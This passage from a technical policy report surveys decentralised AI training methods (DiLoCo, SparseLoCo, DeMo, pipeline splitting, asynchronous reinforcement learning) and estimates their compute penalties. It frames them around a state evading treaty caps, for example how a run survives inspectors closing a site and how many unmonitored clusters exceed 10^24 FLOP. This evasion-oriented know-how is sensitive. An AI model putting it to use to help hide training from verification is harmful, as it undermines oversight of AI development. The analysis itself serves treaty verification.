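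A learner that returns after a long failure copies its state from another learner, and new learners can join partway through the run in the same way. The Google team presents this as a way to use spare chips at different locations. It would also help an evader, because the run could continue at the remaining sites if inspectors closed one.

### Sending fewer bits

The methods so far mainly reduce how often sites communicate, and an operator can combine them with compression, which reduces how much data the sites send each time. Quantisation, as in Streaming DiLoCo, stores each number with fewer bits. Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest, and treats the rest as zero.

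Simply discarding small values damages training. Douillard and colleagues found that 4-bit numbers did no measurable harm to Streaming DiLoCo, but setting some values to zero made the model significantly worse. Error feedback deals with this by saving whatever a site does not send and adding it to the next update. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) combines it with DiLoCo in a method called SparseLoCo. Each site keeps a buffer, e, and does the following in every round:

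e ← βe + Δₘ

message = the largest values in e, at low precision

e ← e − message

The factor β makes old leftovers fade gradually. Suppose that β = 1, so leftovers don't fade, and that a site can send only one value per round. If its outer gradient is (0.9, 0.1, −0.4), it sends 0.9, the largest, and keeps the other two values. If the next outer gradient is (0.1, 0.1, −0.3), the buffer now holds (0.1, 0.2, −0.7), and the site sends −0.7, which includes the −0.4 left over from the first round. Because the buffer accumulates past updates much as momentum does, SparseLoCo drops the separate outer momentum.

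The sites also have to send the position of each value they keep. *Covenant-72B* (2026), which uses SparseLoCo, shortens these positions by selecting the largest values separately within blocks of 64 × 64. A position in a block of 4,096 values takes 12 bits, compared with 37 for a position among 100 billion parameters. If an operator kept 64 values per block and sent each as 2 bits plus its position, each block would shrink from 65,536 bits to 896. In the 100-billion-parameter example with H = 100, each site would then produce about 44 megabits per second, less than the 60 megabits per second of a typical home upload.

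Receiving needs more bandwidth than sending. Different sites keep different values, so the sum of their messages is much less sparse than each message alone. Sites therefore often collect each other's messages separately. With 20 sites, each would receive 19 messages per round, or about 830 megabits per second. A good office connection can still handle this, but the rate grows with the number of sites.

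*DeMo* (Decoupled Momentum Optimization, 2024) applies similar ideas to training that synchronises at every step. In standard training, all replicas keep the same momentum. DeMo lets each replica keep its own momentum and share only the most important components. To find them, each replica applies the discrete cosine transform, also used in JPEG compression, which concentrates most of the information in a few numbers. The replica then subtracts what it has sent from its own momentum, and the remainder accumulates as in error feedback.

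Nedelkoski, Acker and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization*, combined this form of compression with DiLoCo at H = 128. For a small language model trained on two machines, total traffic fell from 94 gigabytes to 6.7. On four machines it fell from 141 gigabytes to 16.8, a smaller proportional saving, as one would expect if compressed traffic grows faster than uncompressed traffic as machines are added.

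### Splitting the layers of one model across sites

In every method above, each site holds at least one complete replica, which sets a minimum size for a site. At 32 bits, the parameters and AdamW's two running averages take up 12 bytes per parameter. A 100-billion-parameter model therefore fills 1.2 terabytes, nearly all the memory of 16 H100s, before the chips store any gradients. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would need about 100 H100s. Lower precision would reduce these numbers. DiLoCo adds little to the memory the chips need. Douillard and colleagues calculate that the shared parameters and outer momentum can stay in the computers' ordinary memory, and that DiLoCo uses about 2% more of the chips' own memory.

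An operator with smaller sites can split the replica itself across them using pipeline parallelism. Each site holds a consecutive group of layers and sends its results, called activations, to the site with the next layers. Gradients then travel in the opposite direction. The sites work on different portions of the data at once so they do not sit idle while a single portion passes through the pipeline.

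These exchanges cannot wait for hundreds of steps, because no site can do its part without the previous site's results. Suppose ten sites with 16 H100s each hold a tenth of a 100-billion-parameter model. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so at 30% utilisation each site could run its tenth of the model on about 80,000 tokens per second. If the activations for one token are 10,000 numbers at 16 bits, each site must send 12.8 gigabits per second to the next site and receive as much back in gradients.

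Larger models need less communication for each FLOP, because doubling the width of the layers doubles the activations but roughly quadruples the computation. In *SWARM Parallelism*, Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) used this relationship to train over poor connections with unreliable machines. They assign several interchangeable machines to each group of layers and send each portion of data along a random path through them. When a machine fails, the system reroutes the data and moves machines to the groups that are short of them. They used this method, with compression, to train a language model on cheap chips with a network slower than 200 megabits per second.

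Compressing activations is harder than compressing gradients between replicas, because each layer works on the compressed output of the one before, and the errors accumulate on the way through the model and again on the way back. In *Subspace Networks*, Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) restrict the activations from the start to a much smaller set of possible patterns, which a site can describe with far fewer numbers. They report reducing traffic up to a hundredfold without making the model worse, and training models with billions of parameters over 80-megabit-per-second connections. In the ten-site example, a hundredfold reduction would cut the traffic on each link to about 130 megabits per second in each direction.

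Operators can also combine the two ways of dividing a run. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) splits some replicas into groups of layers and applies SparseLoCo separately to each group. Machines holding the same layers in different replicas exchange compressed updates every H steps, while machines within a replica pass activations to each other continuously. No machine has to hold the whole model, so a limit on cluster size does not by itself limit model size.

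### Why reinforcement learning splits more easily

The methods described so far are for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then often use reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning. The model generates many attempts at a problem, called traces, and a program scores them. Training then makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

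Generating traces and updating the model are separate jobs, and only the second involves gradients. A site that generates traces needs a recent copy of the model but sends back only text. At 17 bits per token, a 10,000-token trace takes about 170,000 bits, roughly a ten-millionth of the size of the outer gradient of a 100-billion-parameter model. Generating sites also do not need to communicate with each other.

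Delays also do less damage to traces than to gradients. A gradient that arrives late was computed for parameters that have since changed. The updating site can still use a late trace, because it remains a valid attempt at the problem with a correct score, and the site can compute a new gradient from it with the current parameters. Asynchronous reinforcement learning therefore uses traces from an older version of the model, often two to five updates behind, and the generating sites keep working while they receive new versions. If an update takes ten minutes, a link of 2.7 gigabits per second can deliver each new version of a 100-billion-parameter model.

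Generation also takes up much of the computing. According to Epoch AI, memory speed limits generation, so it uses more chip time than its FLOP count suggests. The site that updates the model also has to process every trace again, because the parameters have changed since the trace was generated. In INTELLECT-2, a reinforcement learning run by the company Prime Intellect, the operators discarded groups in which every trace had the same score, since the model could learn nothing from them. The run therefore needed more generation for each update, and the generating machines used four times as much computing power as the updating machines. An inspector who counted only the updating machines would have seen a fifth of the total computing power.

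## Estimating how much computing power a split run loses

A split run can waste computing power in two ways. Chips may stand idle while data travels between sites, though low-communication methods reduce this idle time to a few percent. The model may also be worse than one trained with the same number of operations in a single cluster, so the operator needs more computation to reach the same quality. Compute efficiency measures this second loss as the computation a single cluster would need for an equally good model, divided by the computation the split run uses. At an efficiency of 80%, for example, the split run needs 1.25 times as much computation as a single cluster.

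For eight replicas of a model with a few billion parameters, the evidence supports a value of about 1 to 1.5 for this multiplier. For hundreds or thousands of replicas, the only evidence is extrapolation and a few tests on very small models.

### What happens to the loss with up to eight replicas

Charles and colleagues at Google ran the most systematic tests. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using ordinary data parallelism and using DiLoCo with one, two, four or eight replicas. The replicas synchronised every 30 steps (H = 30). They tuned the batch size and learning rates for each combination, so neither method suffered from poor settings. Models of the same size trained on the same amount of text, normally 20 tokens per parameter. The replicas divided each batch, so eight replicas did no more computing in total than a single cluster.

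The researchers compared the models by their loss, the average error in predicting the next token of text not used in training. The table shows how much higher the loss was with DiLoCo than with data parallelism. The last column gives the gap for eight replicas as extra computation, using a method explained below.

| Model size (parameters) | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas | Computation multiplier at 8 replicas |
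|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% | 2.2 |
| 180 million | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% | 1.6 |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% | 1.4 |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% | 1.25 |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested | unknown |

Adding replicas made the models worse, but the effect was smaller for larger models. With two replicas, the 2.4-billion-parameter model was even slightly better than its single-cluster equivalent.

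Charles and colleagues used the 10-billion-parameter model, and another of 4 billion, to check the trend. A full search for the best settings would have taken too much computing power at these sizes, so they predicted the settings from the smaller models. DiLoCo with two replicas again did slightly better than data parallelism. With four replicas, the gap between DiLoCo and data parallelism stopped shrinking and was 0.26% at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.27% at 4 billion and 0.29% at 10 billion. The curves fitted to the smaller models had implied that four replicas would match data parallelism at around 4 billion parameters and beat it at 10 billion. Imperfect settings may explain the difference, but the result is a reason not to assume that the loss vanishes at frontier scale. The same curves imply that eight replicas would match data parallelism at about 10 billion parameters, a combination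 Charles and colleagues did not test.

### How a small gap in loss becomes a large gap in computation

A gap of 1.1% sounds negligible, but loss falls very slowly as developers add computation. For data parallelism, Charles and colleagues fitted this curve, where N is the number of parameters:

loss ≈ 18.1 × N^−0.0953

At 6 FLOP per parameter per token and 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP. Doubling the size of the model therefore quadruples the computation but lowers the loss by only 6.4%, so doubling the computation lowers it by about 3%.

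Reversing the relationship gives the computation needed to close a gap:

multiplier ≈ (1 + gap)^21

The exponent is 21 because loss falls with the 0.0477th power of computation, and 1 / 0.0477 is about 21. A gap of 1.1% gives a multiplier of about 1.25, and a gap of 3.9% gives 2.2. By this estimate, the 2.4-billion-parameter model trained with eight replicas was about as good as a 2.15-billion-parameter model trained in one cluster using 80% as much computation.

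The exponent is so large that an error of half a percentage point in the gap changes the multiplier by about 11%. Charles and colleagues report that their curves predicted the loss of the two largest models to within a few percent, which is good for a scaling law but too coarse to predict differences of 1%.

The conversion may also underestimate the computing power lost for large models. No model can predict text perfectly, so loss curves flatten as models improve, and closing the same percentage gap takes more computation. Between 4 and 10 billion parameters, the data-parallel loss fell more slowly than the fitted curve. At that slope, closing a 1% gap would take about 34% more computation, compared with 23% on the fitted curve. Untuned settings may again explain part of the slowdown.

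The estimated loss also depends on the baseline. DiLoCo with one replica is ordinary training with an extra momentum step every 30 steps, and it needs no second site, so a lawful developer with a single cluster could use it too. Charles and colleagues found that it beat standard data parallelism at every size they tuned. Compared with this stronger baseline, training the 2.4-billion-parameter model with eight replicas took about 1.36 times as much computation.

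### An independent replication

Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024), in *OpenDiLoCo*, repeated the original DiLoCo experiments at Prime Intellect and then trained a larger model of 1.1 billion parameters. Four replicas each used a machine with eight H100s. The baseline was a data-parallel run with the same amount of data and computation.

The baseline reached a perplexity of 10.52. DiLoCo reached 10.76 with H = 125 and 11.14 with H = 500. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so DiLoCo's loss was 1.0% and 2.4% higher than the baseline's. The paper does not give a multiplier for the extra computation, but the formula above converts these gaps to multipliers of about 1.2 and 1.7. These estimates are rough because the formula comes from different training data and assumes that the operator enlarges the model and the dataset together.

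The researchers also ran the H = 500 version on machines in Canada, Finland and two American states, joined by links of 127 to 935 megabits per second. Each replica trained alone for about 67 minutes between exchanges, which took about five minutes each, or 6.9% of the total time. Combining that idle time with the multiplier of 1.7 gives about 1.8 times the chip time of a single cluster, with most of the increase due to the weaker model rather than the slow links.

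Jaghouar and colleagues' result for a model with 150 million parameters looks much better than that of Charles and colleagues. Eight replicas with H = 500 finished at a perplexity of 13.73, almost the same as the baseline's 13.68. This is probably due to two differences. Jaghouar and colleagues reused the settings of the original DiLoCo paper, whereas Charles and colleagues tuned each method separately, which usually helps the baseline. Jaghouar and colleagues also trained for much longer, on nearly 2,500 tokens per parameter by their published settings. DiLoCo started slowly and caught up only at the end. After half as many steps, eight replicas were clearly worse than the baseline, and the researchers recommended four for a run of that length.

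### Extrapolating to thousands of replicas

Epoch AI interprets the results of Charles and colleagues to mean that going from one replica to eight is equivalent to cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5, but it does not show its calculation. The conversion above gives 1.5 for the 550-million-parameter model and 1.36 for the largest tuned model, so Epoch AI's figure is reasonable for the middle of the tested range and slightly overstates the loss at the top.

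Epoch AI then extends the figure "naively" to 10,000 replicas and gets a factor of 6. The underlying rule is that the multiplier grows as a power of the number of replicas, M:

multiplier = M^0.195

The exponent is 0.195 because 8^0.195 = 1.5. The rule assumes that each eightfold increase in replicas multiplies the computing power needed by 1.5, which is 1.14 per doubling, however many replicas there already are.

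Charles and colleagues also fitted a single formula for loss that covers both model size and number of replicas, which gives a second, higher extrapolation from the same data.

| Replicas | Multiplier, Epoch AI's rule | Compute efficiency, Epoch AI's rule | Multiplier, joint formula of Charles and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 67% | 1.6 |
| 64 | 2.25 | 44% | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 26% | 5.1 |
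| 10,000 | 6.0 | 17% | 8.8 |

Only the first row lies within the range of the experiments, and the last is 1,250 times beyond it. The joint formula also assumes that extra replicas have the same effect at every model size, but the measured effect varied with size. A formula that allowed for this variation predicted the 2.4-billion-parameter results better.

If Epoch AI's rule is right, inefficiency delays an evader but does not stop one. Doubling the number of sites doubles the available computation and raises the computation needed for the same result by 14%, so useful computation still grows by a factor of 1.75. With one replica per cluster, Epoch AI's penalty would raise the number of unmonitored 16-H100 clusters needed to pass 10^24 FLOP in 100 days from 25 to about 53, or roughly 850 H100s, which is still a small number for a state.

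Adding sites would stop helping only if each doubling of replicas doubled the computing power needed to train the same model, because the extra chips would then only make up for the extra waste.

### Why the true cost could be higher or lower

The main reason to expect a higher cost is that each doubling seems to cost more than the one before. In the 2.4-billion-parameter results, going from two replicas to four raised the cost by about 8%, and going from four to eight raised it by 19%. Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, in tests on a model with 134 million parameters, measured the loss of ordinary DiLoCo with up to 16 replicas and H = 30:

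| Replicas | Loss | Cost of the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.941 | – |
| 4 | 2.961 | 1.15 |
| 8 | 3.029 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 3.143 | 2.2 |

The last column again uses the conversion formula. By this estimate, going from eight replicas to 16 already exceeded the factor of 2 at which adding sites stops helping. However, the model was very small and the researchers did not tune the other settings for each number of replicas, which probably exaggerates the loss. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, by contrast, found only a slight loss of quality between eight and 16 replicas.

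*High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) helps explain the pattern by analyzing a simplified version of DiLoCo. In this version, dividing a fixed batch among more replicas adds noise, though the formal proof covers only data with nearly uniform statistical properties. If each replica keeps the same batch size, so that the total batch grows, adding replicas always helps.

This suggests that the amount of data each replica processes per step matters, as well as the number of replicas. Horoi and colleagues tested up to 128 replicas on a model with 178 million parameters, with a total batch of about 524,000 tokens. Each of the 128 replicas therefore processed about 4,100 tokens per step, or two sequences of text. DiLoCo's loss kept rising as they added replicas. Frontier runs use much larger batches. DeepSeek-V3's batch of 63 million tokens would give each of 128 replicas almost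 half a million tokens per step, but would give each of 10,000 replicas only 6,300, close to the conditions of the small test. On this reasoning, the small-model results are too pessimistic about a hundred large sites but may be a fair guide to 10,000 tiny ones. Nobody has tested this directly.

Longer synchronisation intervals would also waste more computing power. Charles and colleagues varied the interval H from 1 to 300 and found that, above H = 1, a model's loss rose with H, though less for larger models. Their main results use H = 30, which still needs fast links. In their simulation of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, keeping chips busy 95% of the time requires links of 127 gigabits per second at H = 50 and 28 at H = 300, if the chips wait for each exchange. An evader with slower links would have to use a longer interval, overlap communication with computing, or compress the updates,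 and the scaling laws cover none of these. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, the perplexity of ordinary DiLoCo after 10 billion tokens rose from 18.65 at H = 100 to 28.17 at H = 1,000. Those runs were short, and at H = 1,000 the replicas had combined their work only a few times.

However, better ways of combining the replicas could reduce the loss. In tests by Horoi and colleagues, for example, IsoLoCo narrowed but did not close the gap to data parallelism. An operator can also use fewer replicas than sites by having neighbouring sites, connected by dedicated fibre, train one replica together. A run across 100 sites in ten groups would then have the loss expected for ten replicas rather than 100.

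### Google's tests with eight learners

Google's 2026 results suggest a smaller loss of computing power. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* compares eight learners with a synchronous baseline on models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, trained on 26, 72 and 141 billion tokens respectively. At each size, the two methods produced models that scored about the same on standard tests of reading, reasoning and image understanding. Results were similar for mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network processes each token.

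The team's largest comparison used a 5-billion-parameter model and a trillion tokens. Without hardware failures, the baseline averaged 70.1 on the text tests and 58.7 on the image tests, and the split version averaged 69.8 and 58.8.

The split run again did better relative to the baseline with longer training. For a 2-billion-parameter model, the eight learners were 0.7 points behind the baseline on text after 26 billion tokens, 0.3 points ahead after 260 billion and 0.4 points ahead after 1.3 trillion.

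These results seem to contradict the multiplier of 1.25 to 1.5, but much of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. A loss of a fifth of the computation would be hard to see in benchmark scores. When the 2-billion-parameter baseline trained on ten times as much data, its text average rose from 55.1 to 61.8, and a further fivefold increase raised it to 64.5. At those rates, 25% more data adds about half a point. The 5-billion-parameter baseline varied by 0.4 points on text and 0.9 on images between runs that differed only in the simulated hardware failures. The differences were larger after further training. On a set of school mathematics problems, two models that Google had pre-trained by the same split method, with and without simulated failures, scored 28.7 and 35.4.

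Google's results are thus compatible with no loss and with the loss of about 20% that Charles and colleagues measured at a similar size. They rule out a large loss, such as a halving of compute efficiency, for eight learners at this scale.

The merging method also affects the results. With 16 learners, Google's method, which averages the lengths and directions of the updates separately, scored 54.5 on text and 33.6 on images on average, against 52.7 and 28.2 for plain averaging. Eight learners still did better on images, with an average of 37.6. The team expects larger models and longer training to reduce the difference. It also tried the merging technique that IsoLoCo builds on, which did worse than Google's own, possibly because Google's learners merge part of the model at almost every step.

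Most importantly, Google kept the number of learners at eight and increased the size of the model and the amount of data, which reduces the penalty, while Epoch AI kept the measurements fixed and increased the number of replicas, which raises it. A state with eight large hidden sites would be close to Google's case, and one with a thousand small sites would be closer to Epoch AI's.

### Why one huge cluster also wastes time

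The comparison so far assumes that a single cluster works perfectly, but large clusters have frequent hardware failures. If each chip fails once a year on average, a run with 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. Each failure stalls a synchronous run for tens of seconds while the system removes the faulty group of chips and reorganises the rest. In a run with eight independent learners, the same failure stalls only one of them.

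*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* simulates the effect on goodput, the share of allocated machine time spent on useful training steps. The last column divides the two figures to show how much more chip time the synchronous run needs for the same number of useful steps.

| Chips in the run | Goodput, one synchronous run | Goodput, eight learners | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 88% | 98% | 1.11 |
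| 300,000 | 80% | 96% | 1.20 |
| 600,000 | 69% | 94% | 1.36 |
| 1.2 million | 58% | 88% | 1.52 |
| 2.4 million | 40% | 80% | 2.00 |

In these figures, a split run has the same goodput as a single run the size of one of its learners. Each learner in a 1.2-million-chip run has 150,000 chips, so the whole system achieves 88% goodput, as a single run of 150,000 chips would. The synchronous baseline is already strong because it can continue with fewer chips after a failure. Without that ability, its goodput at 1.2 million chips would be 27%.

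At 1.2 million chips, the split run's gain in goodput cancels even Epoch AI's penalty of 1.5 for eight replicas. If the penalty is only 1.25, the split run needs about a fifth less chip time than the synchronous one.

This result is limited in two ways. First, the failure rate and chip counts are assumptions that the team calls aggressive and arbitrary, and its real experiments used only thousands of chips. Second, the advantage comes from making the learners independent, which does not require separate sites. An operator with one large campus could run eight learners inside it and get the same goodput. If that became normal practice, the lawful developer would accept the same slight loss of quality as the evader, and splitting the run between sites would put the evader at almost no further disadvantage.

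For small forbidden runs, goodput hardly matters. At the same failure rate, a cluster of 850 H100s would have a fault about once every ten hours and so would waste little time. Splitting the run would therefore gain nothing in goodput and would still bring the penalty in quality.

### How far the measurements are from frontier runs

To measure the loss from splitting a run, researchers must also train an equivalent model in a single cluster, which doubles the computation the experiment needs. This is probably why direct comparisons are small, even though developers have completed larger split runs such as INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B. The table lists the largest comparisons in the studies above, with computation estimated as 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

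| Comparison | Model size | Replicas | Synchronisation interval (H) | Computation in one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 5 billion | 8 | 24 | 3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Charles and colleagues, largest model | 10 billion | up to 4 | 30 | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Charles and colleagues, largest with 8 replicas | 2.4 billion | 8 | 30 | 7 × 10^20 FLOP |
| Horoi and colleagues, most replicas | 178 million | 128 | 30 | 4 × 10^18 FLOP |

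Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest models had used about a thousand times more computation than the largest decentralised runs, which reached 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest models therefore used around 6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 20,000 times the computation in Google's largest comparison. That gap has probably widened since, because Epoch AI estimated that the computation used in frontier training was growing about fivefold a year.

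The comparisons are closer in size to the lower treaty thresholds. Google's used about 33 times less computing power than the strictest proposed cap on a training run, 10^24 FLOP, and about 33,000 times less than the loosest, 10^27 FLOP.

The table also shows that the tests with many replicas used tiny models, while the tests with larger models used few replicas. An evader under a strict cluster limit would need many replicas and a large model at once, probably with long intervals and heavy compression as well. Epoch AI notes that many of these techniques have not been tested at scale or in combination. Their penalties might simply multiply, or the techniques might interfere with one another and make the result worse.

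A government could get a better estimate by paying for an experiment. It would train the same model twice in one building, once in a single cluster and once in 50 or so separate groups with artificially slowed links between them. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the level where the strictest proposed cap applies, takes about 390 H100s for 100 days at 30% utilisation. Comparing the two runs would measure the penalty at that level.

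## Comparing the estimates with models trained across separate sites

The largest published training run split between sites with slow links used about 16 times as much computation as Google's largest controlled comparison. Runs of this size show that low-communication training works at up to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the strictest proposed cap on a training run. But most of them had no matching single-cluster run, so they give only rough evidence of how much computation the split wasted.

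The table lists the main models trained across separate sites. The computation range for Protocol Model 8B comes from Epoch AI, and the other computation figures are based on an assumed 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Computation | Sites | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | up to 14, run by approved contributors | DiLoCo, H = 100, 8-bit updates |
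| Protocol Model 8B (Pluralis Research) | 8 billion | 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP | machines joined over the internet | layers split across machines |
| Consilience 40B (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | approved contributors | DeMo |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 72 billion | 5 × 10^23 FLOP | 17 on average, open to anyone | SparseLoCo, H = 30 |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research) | 8.6 billion | 3 × 10^22 FLOP | 330 contributed machines, open to anyone | layers split across machines |
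| Google's 12-billion model | 12 billion | not announced | four US regions, one operator | Decoupled DiLoCo |
| INTELLECT-2 (Prime Intellect) | 32 billion | no comparable figure | over 800 machines generating traces | asynchronous reinforcement learning |

### Runs with a single-cluster baseline

Pluralis-8B has the best baseline of the runs in the table. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pluralis Research trained it over 40 days on 500 billion tokens, mostly with consumer graphics cards on ordinary internet connections. Each machine held one of seven groups of layers, so no contributor had the whole model. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The researchers also trained a centralised reference model, and the split run's final loss was within "a small margin" of the reference model's. A 1% gap in loss is equivalent to roughly 23% more computation,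 so a small margin could still mean that the split run wasted a noticeable amount of computing power, but not a severe amount.

The contributed machines were also less efficient, processing 4.2 tokens per trillion FLOP of rated capacity, 63% of what a centralised H100 cluster achieves. Their utilisation was about 22%, compared with 34% for the cluster. The run therefore needed 1.6 times as much chip capacity as a centralised cluster to process the same number of tokens, not counting any loss of quality.

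A second baseline gives a worse result. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) used DiLoCo to train one small model across three supercomputers with different hardware. After 20,000 steps its perplexity was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a centralised run. The conversion from loss to computation used for earlier tests gives a multiplier of about 3.5, but this estimate is rough because the model and dataset are so unlike those behind the formula. Small models and long intervals between synchronisations both make DiLoCo's loss worse, and both probably contributed here. Communication time was not the cause, since it added only 6% to the running time with H = 1,000.

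### What Covenant-72B and the other large runs can show

Covenant-72B is the largest of the runs open to contributors. Its developers tested it in the same way as models that other organisations had trained in single clusters. The table gives the scores reported in *Covenant-72B* for the average of seven standard multiple-choice tests and for one of those tests, MMLU, which covers school and university subjects.

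| Model | Training | Computation | Average of seven tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | split | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 69.6% | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 (65 billion parameters) | single cluster | 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 69.3% | 65.5% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | single cluster | 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 71.3% | 65.6% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | single cluster | 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP | 61.3% | 41.7% |
| INTELLECT-1 | split | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 57.7% | 32.7% |
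| Consilience 40B | split | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 49.0% | 24.2% |

Covenant-72B did about as well as K2 with slightly less computation. Its developers acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, because the models differ in data, training recipe and how they divide text into tokens. They suggest that differences in data and training recipe explain why their model scored lower on some tests. The same differences could also explain why it scored higher on others, and newer, cleaner data could hide a loss in performance from splitting the run. By Epoch AI's rule, a run with 17 replicas needs about 1.7 times as much computation as a run on a single cluster. Two or three years of improvement in data could easily make up for that, so the result neither confirms nor contradicts the rule.

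INTELLECT-1 scored a little below LLaMA-2-7B, which was trained with 40% more computation. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a programming model trained with a similar amount of computation, and concludes that the loss of quality was modest. A match with one specialised model is weak evidence for that conclusion.

Consilience did much worse. MMLU questions have four possible answers, so its score of 24.2% is no better than guessing. The checkpoint came from the first run of a project that was still in progress, and the result cannot show whether the method, the data or an unfinished run was responsible.

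These runs are better evidence about idle time. INTELLECT-1's sites computed for about 38 minutes and then stopped to synchronise, for 7 minutes according to Epoch AI or 8.3 according to the *Covenant-72B* paper, so the chips were busy 82% to 84% of the time. Covenant-72B trained for 20 minutes and synchronised for 70 seconds, so its chips were busy about 94.5% of the time, even though the model was seven times larger.

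*Covenant-72B* gives link speeds of at most 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, which do not fit its other figures. Even compressed by a factor of 146, each site's update is about 16 gigabits, so downloading the updates of 19 other sites at 500 megabits per second would take ten minutes, not 70 seconds. The times roughly fit if the speeds are in megabytes per second, which would make the links about 4 gigabits per second for downloads and 0.9 for uploads, equivalent to a fast business connection. An operator could still use a 500-megabit link by downloading updates while the chips kept computing, since the average traffic is only about 240 megabits per second.

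These timings don't include the losses that come with running a network of strangers. For Covenant-72B, a validator tested whether each site's update reduced the error on a sample of data, and a blockchain system rewarded the contributors. On average, 24.4 sites submitted updates in each round and the network used 16.9 of them, so it discarded about 30% of the work. Participation also fell short of the plan, and the developers had to extend the training schedule to reach their target number of tokens.

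Google's run is the only one in the table by a company with many data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four separate US regions with links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have allowed. The comparison is with conventional training over the same links, which would have spent most of its time waiting because a 12-billion-parameter gradient takes 38 to 96 seconds to send at those speeds. Training in a single cluster would not have this delay.

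Douillard also reports that Google's Gemma 4 models had benchmark scores of 64.1% with Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% with ordinary training, but does not give the models' size. The 64.4% equals the average of the text and image scores of the 5-billion-parameter baseline in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. The scores are therefore probably for that smaller model, and the quality of the model trained across four regions remains unpublished.

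INTELLECT-2 shows that more than 800 machines can generate traces for one reinforcement learning run. The run started from an existing model, QwQ-32B, so it provides no evidence about pre-training. Prime Intellect used a centralised cluster for the larger successor, INTELLECT-3.

### How fast volunteer runs are growing

All the runs in the table except Google's relied on volunteer networks, whose members contribute computers, sometimes for payment. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest of these runs had grown by a factor of 600,000 since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. Frontier runs grew about fivefold a year, so the thousandfold gap between the two was shrinking by a factor of four each year. At those rates, Epoch AI expected volunteer networks to catch up around mid-2031.

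This extrapolation starts from a tiny base. Dividing the 6 × 10^23 FLOP of the largest run by 600,000 gives 10^18 FLOP for 2020, which one H100 at 30% utilisation performs in under an hour. Growth this fast is easy early on because a project can multiply its size by recruiting a few dozen more machines.

Newer runs have fallen behind the trend. By early October 2026, the trend implied a run of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Covenant-72B, which was already training when Epoch AI wrote, used a twelfth of that, and Pluralis-8B, completed later, used about a two-hundredth. No larger volunteer run appears to have been published. Nine months is a short time to judge a trend based on a few large projects, and one big run could restore it.

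*You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion article in Fair Observer, is more optimistic. It describes volunteer networks as training "frontier-scale models" and closing the gap faster than either the United States or China. Its claim about growth is similar to Epoch AI's, but its claim about scale is wrong by a factor of at least a thousand. It also reports that the Pluralis run used thousands of graphics processors, while Avraham and colleagues count 330 contributor nodes and a small number of their own.

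### Whether volunteer networks can find enough chips

Epoch AI thinks a shortage of chips, rather than bandwidth, will limit volunteer networks. INTELLECT-1 sent every value in its updates, in 8-bit form. Epoch AI calculates that sending only a quarter of the values, in 4-bit form, would allow a model eight times larger over the same links. If the training data grew in proportion, the run would use 64 times as much computation. Exchanging updates while the chips keep computing would multiply this by another four, to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

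Covenant-72B is a partial test of this forecast. It is 7.2 times as large as INTELLECT-1 but was trained on about the same number of tokens, so it took only eight times as much computation. The training method worked for the larger model, but the network did not supply enough chips to train on a larger dataset as well.

The networks are small by industrial standards. Pluralis-8B's throughput of 170,000 tokens per second implies machines with a combined rated speed of about 4 × 10^16 FLOP per second, equal to 40 H100s. Epoch AI puts the Covenant network's effective speed at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about 300 times less than a frontier data centre. The run's settings, under which 17 sites processed some 200 million tokens every 21 minutes, imply only about 7 × 10^16 FLOP per second, more than 4,000 times less than a frontier data centre. This lower figure agrees better with Epoch AI's statement,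 based on Folding@home, that the largest networks could grow by at least 30 times.

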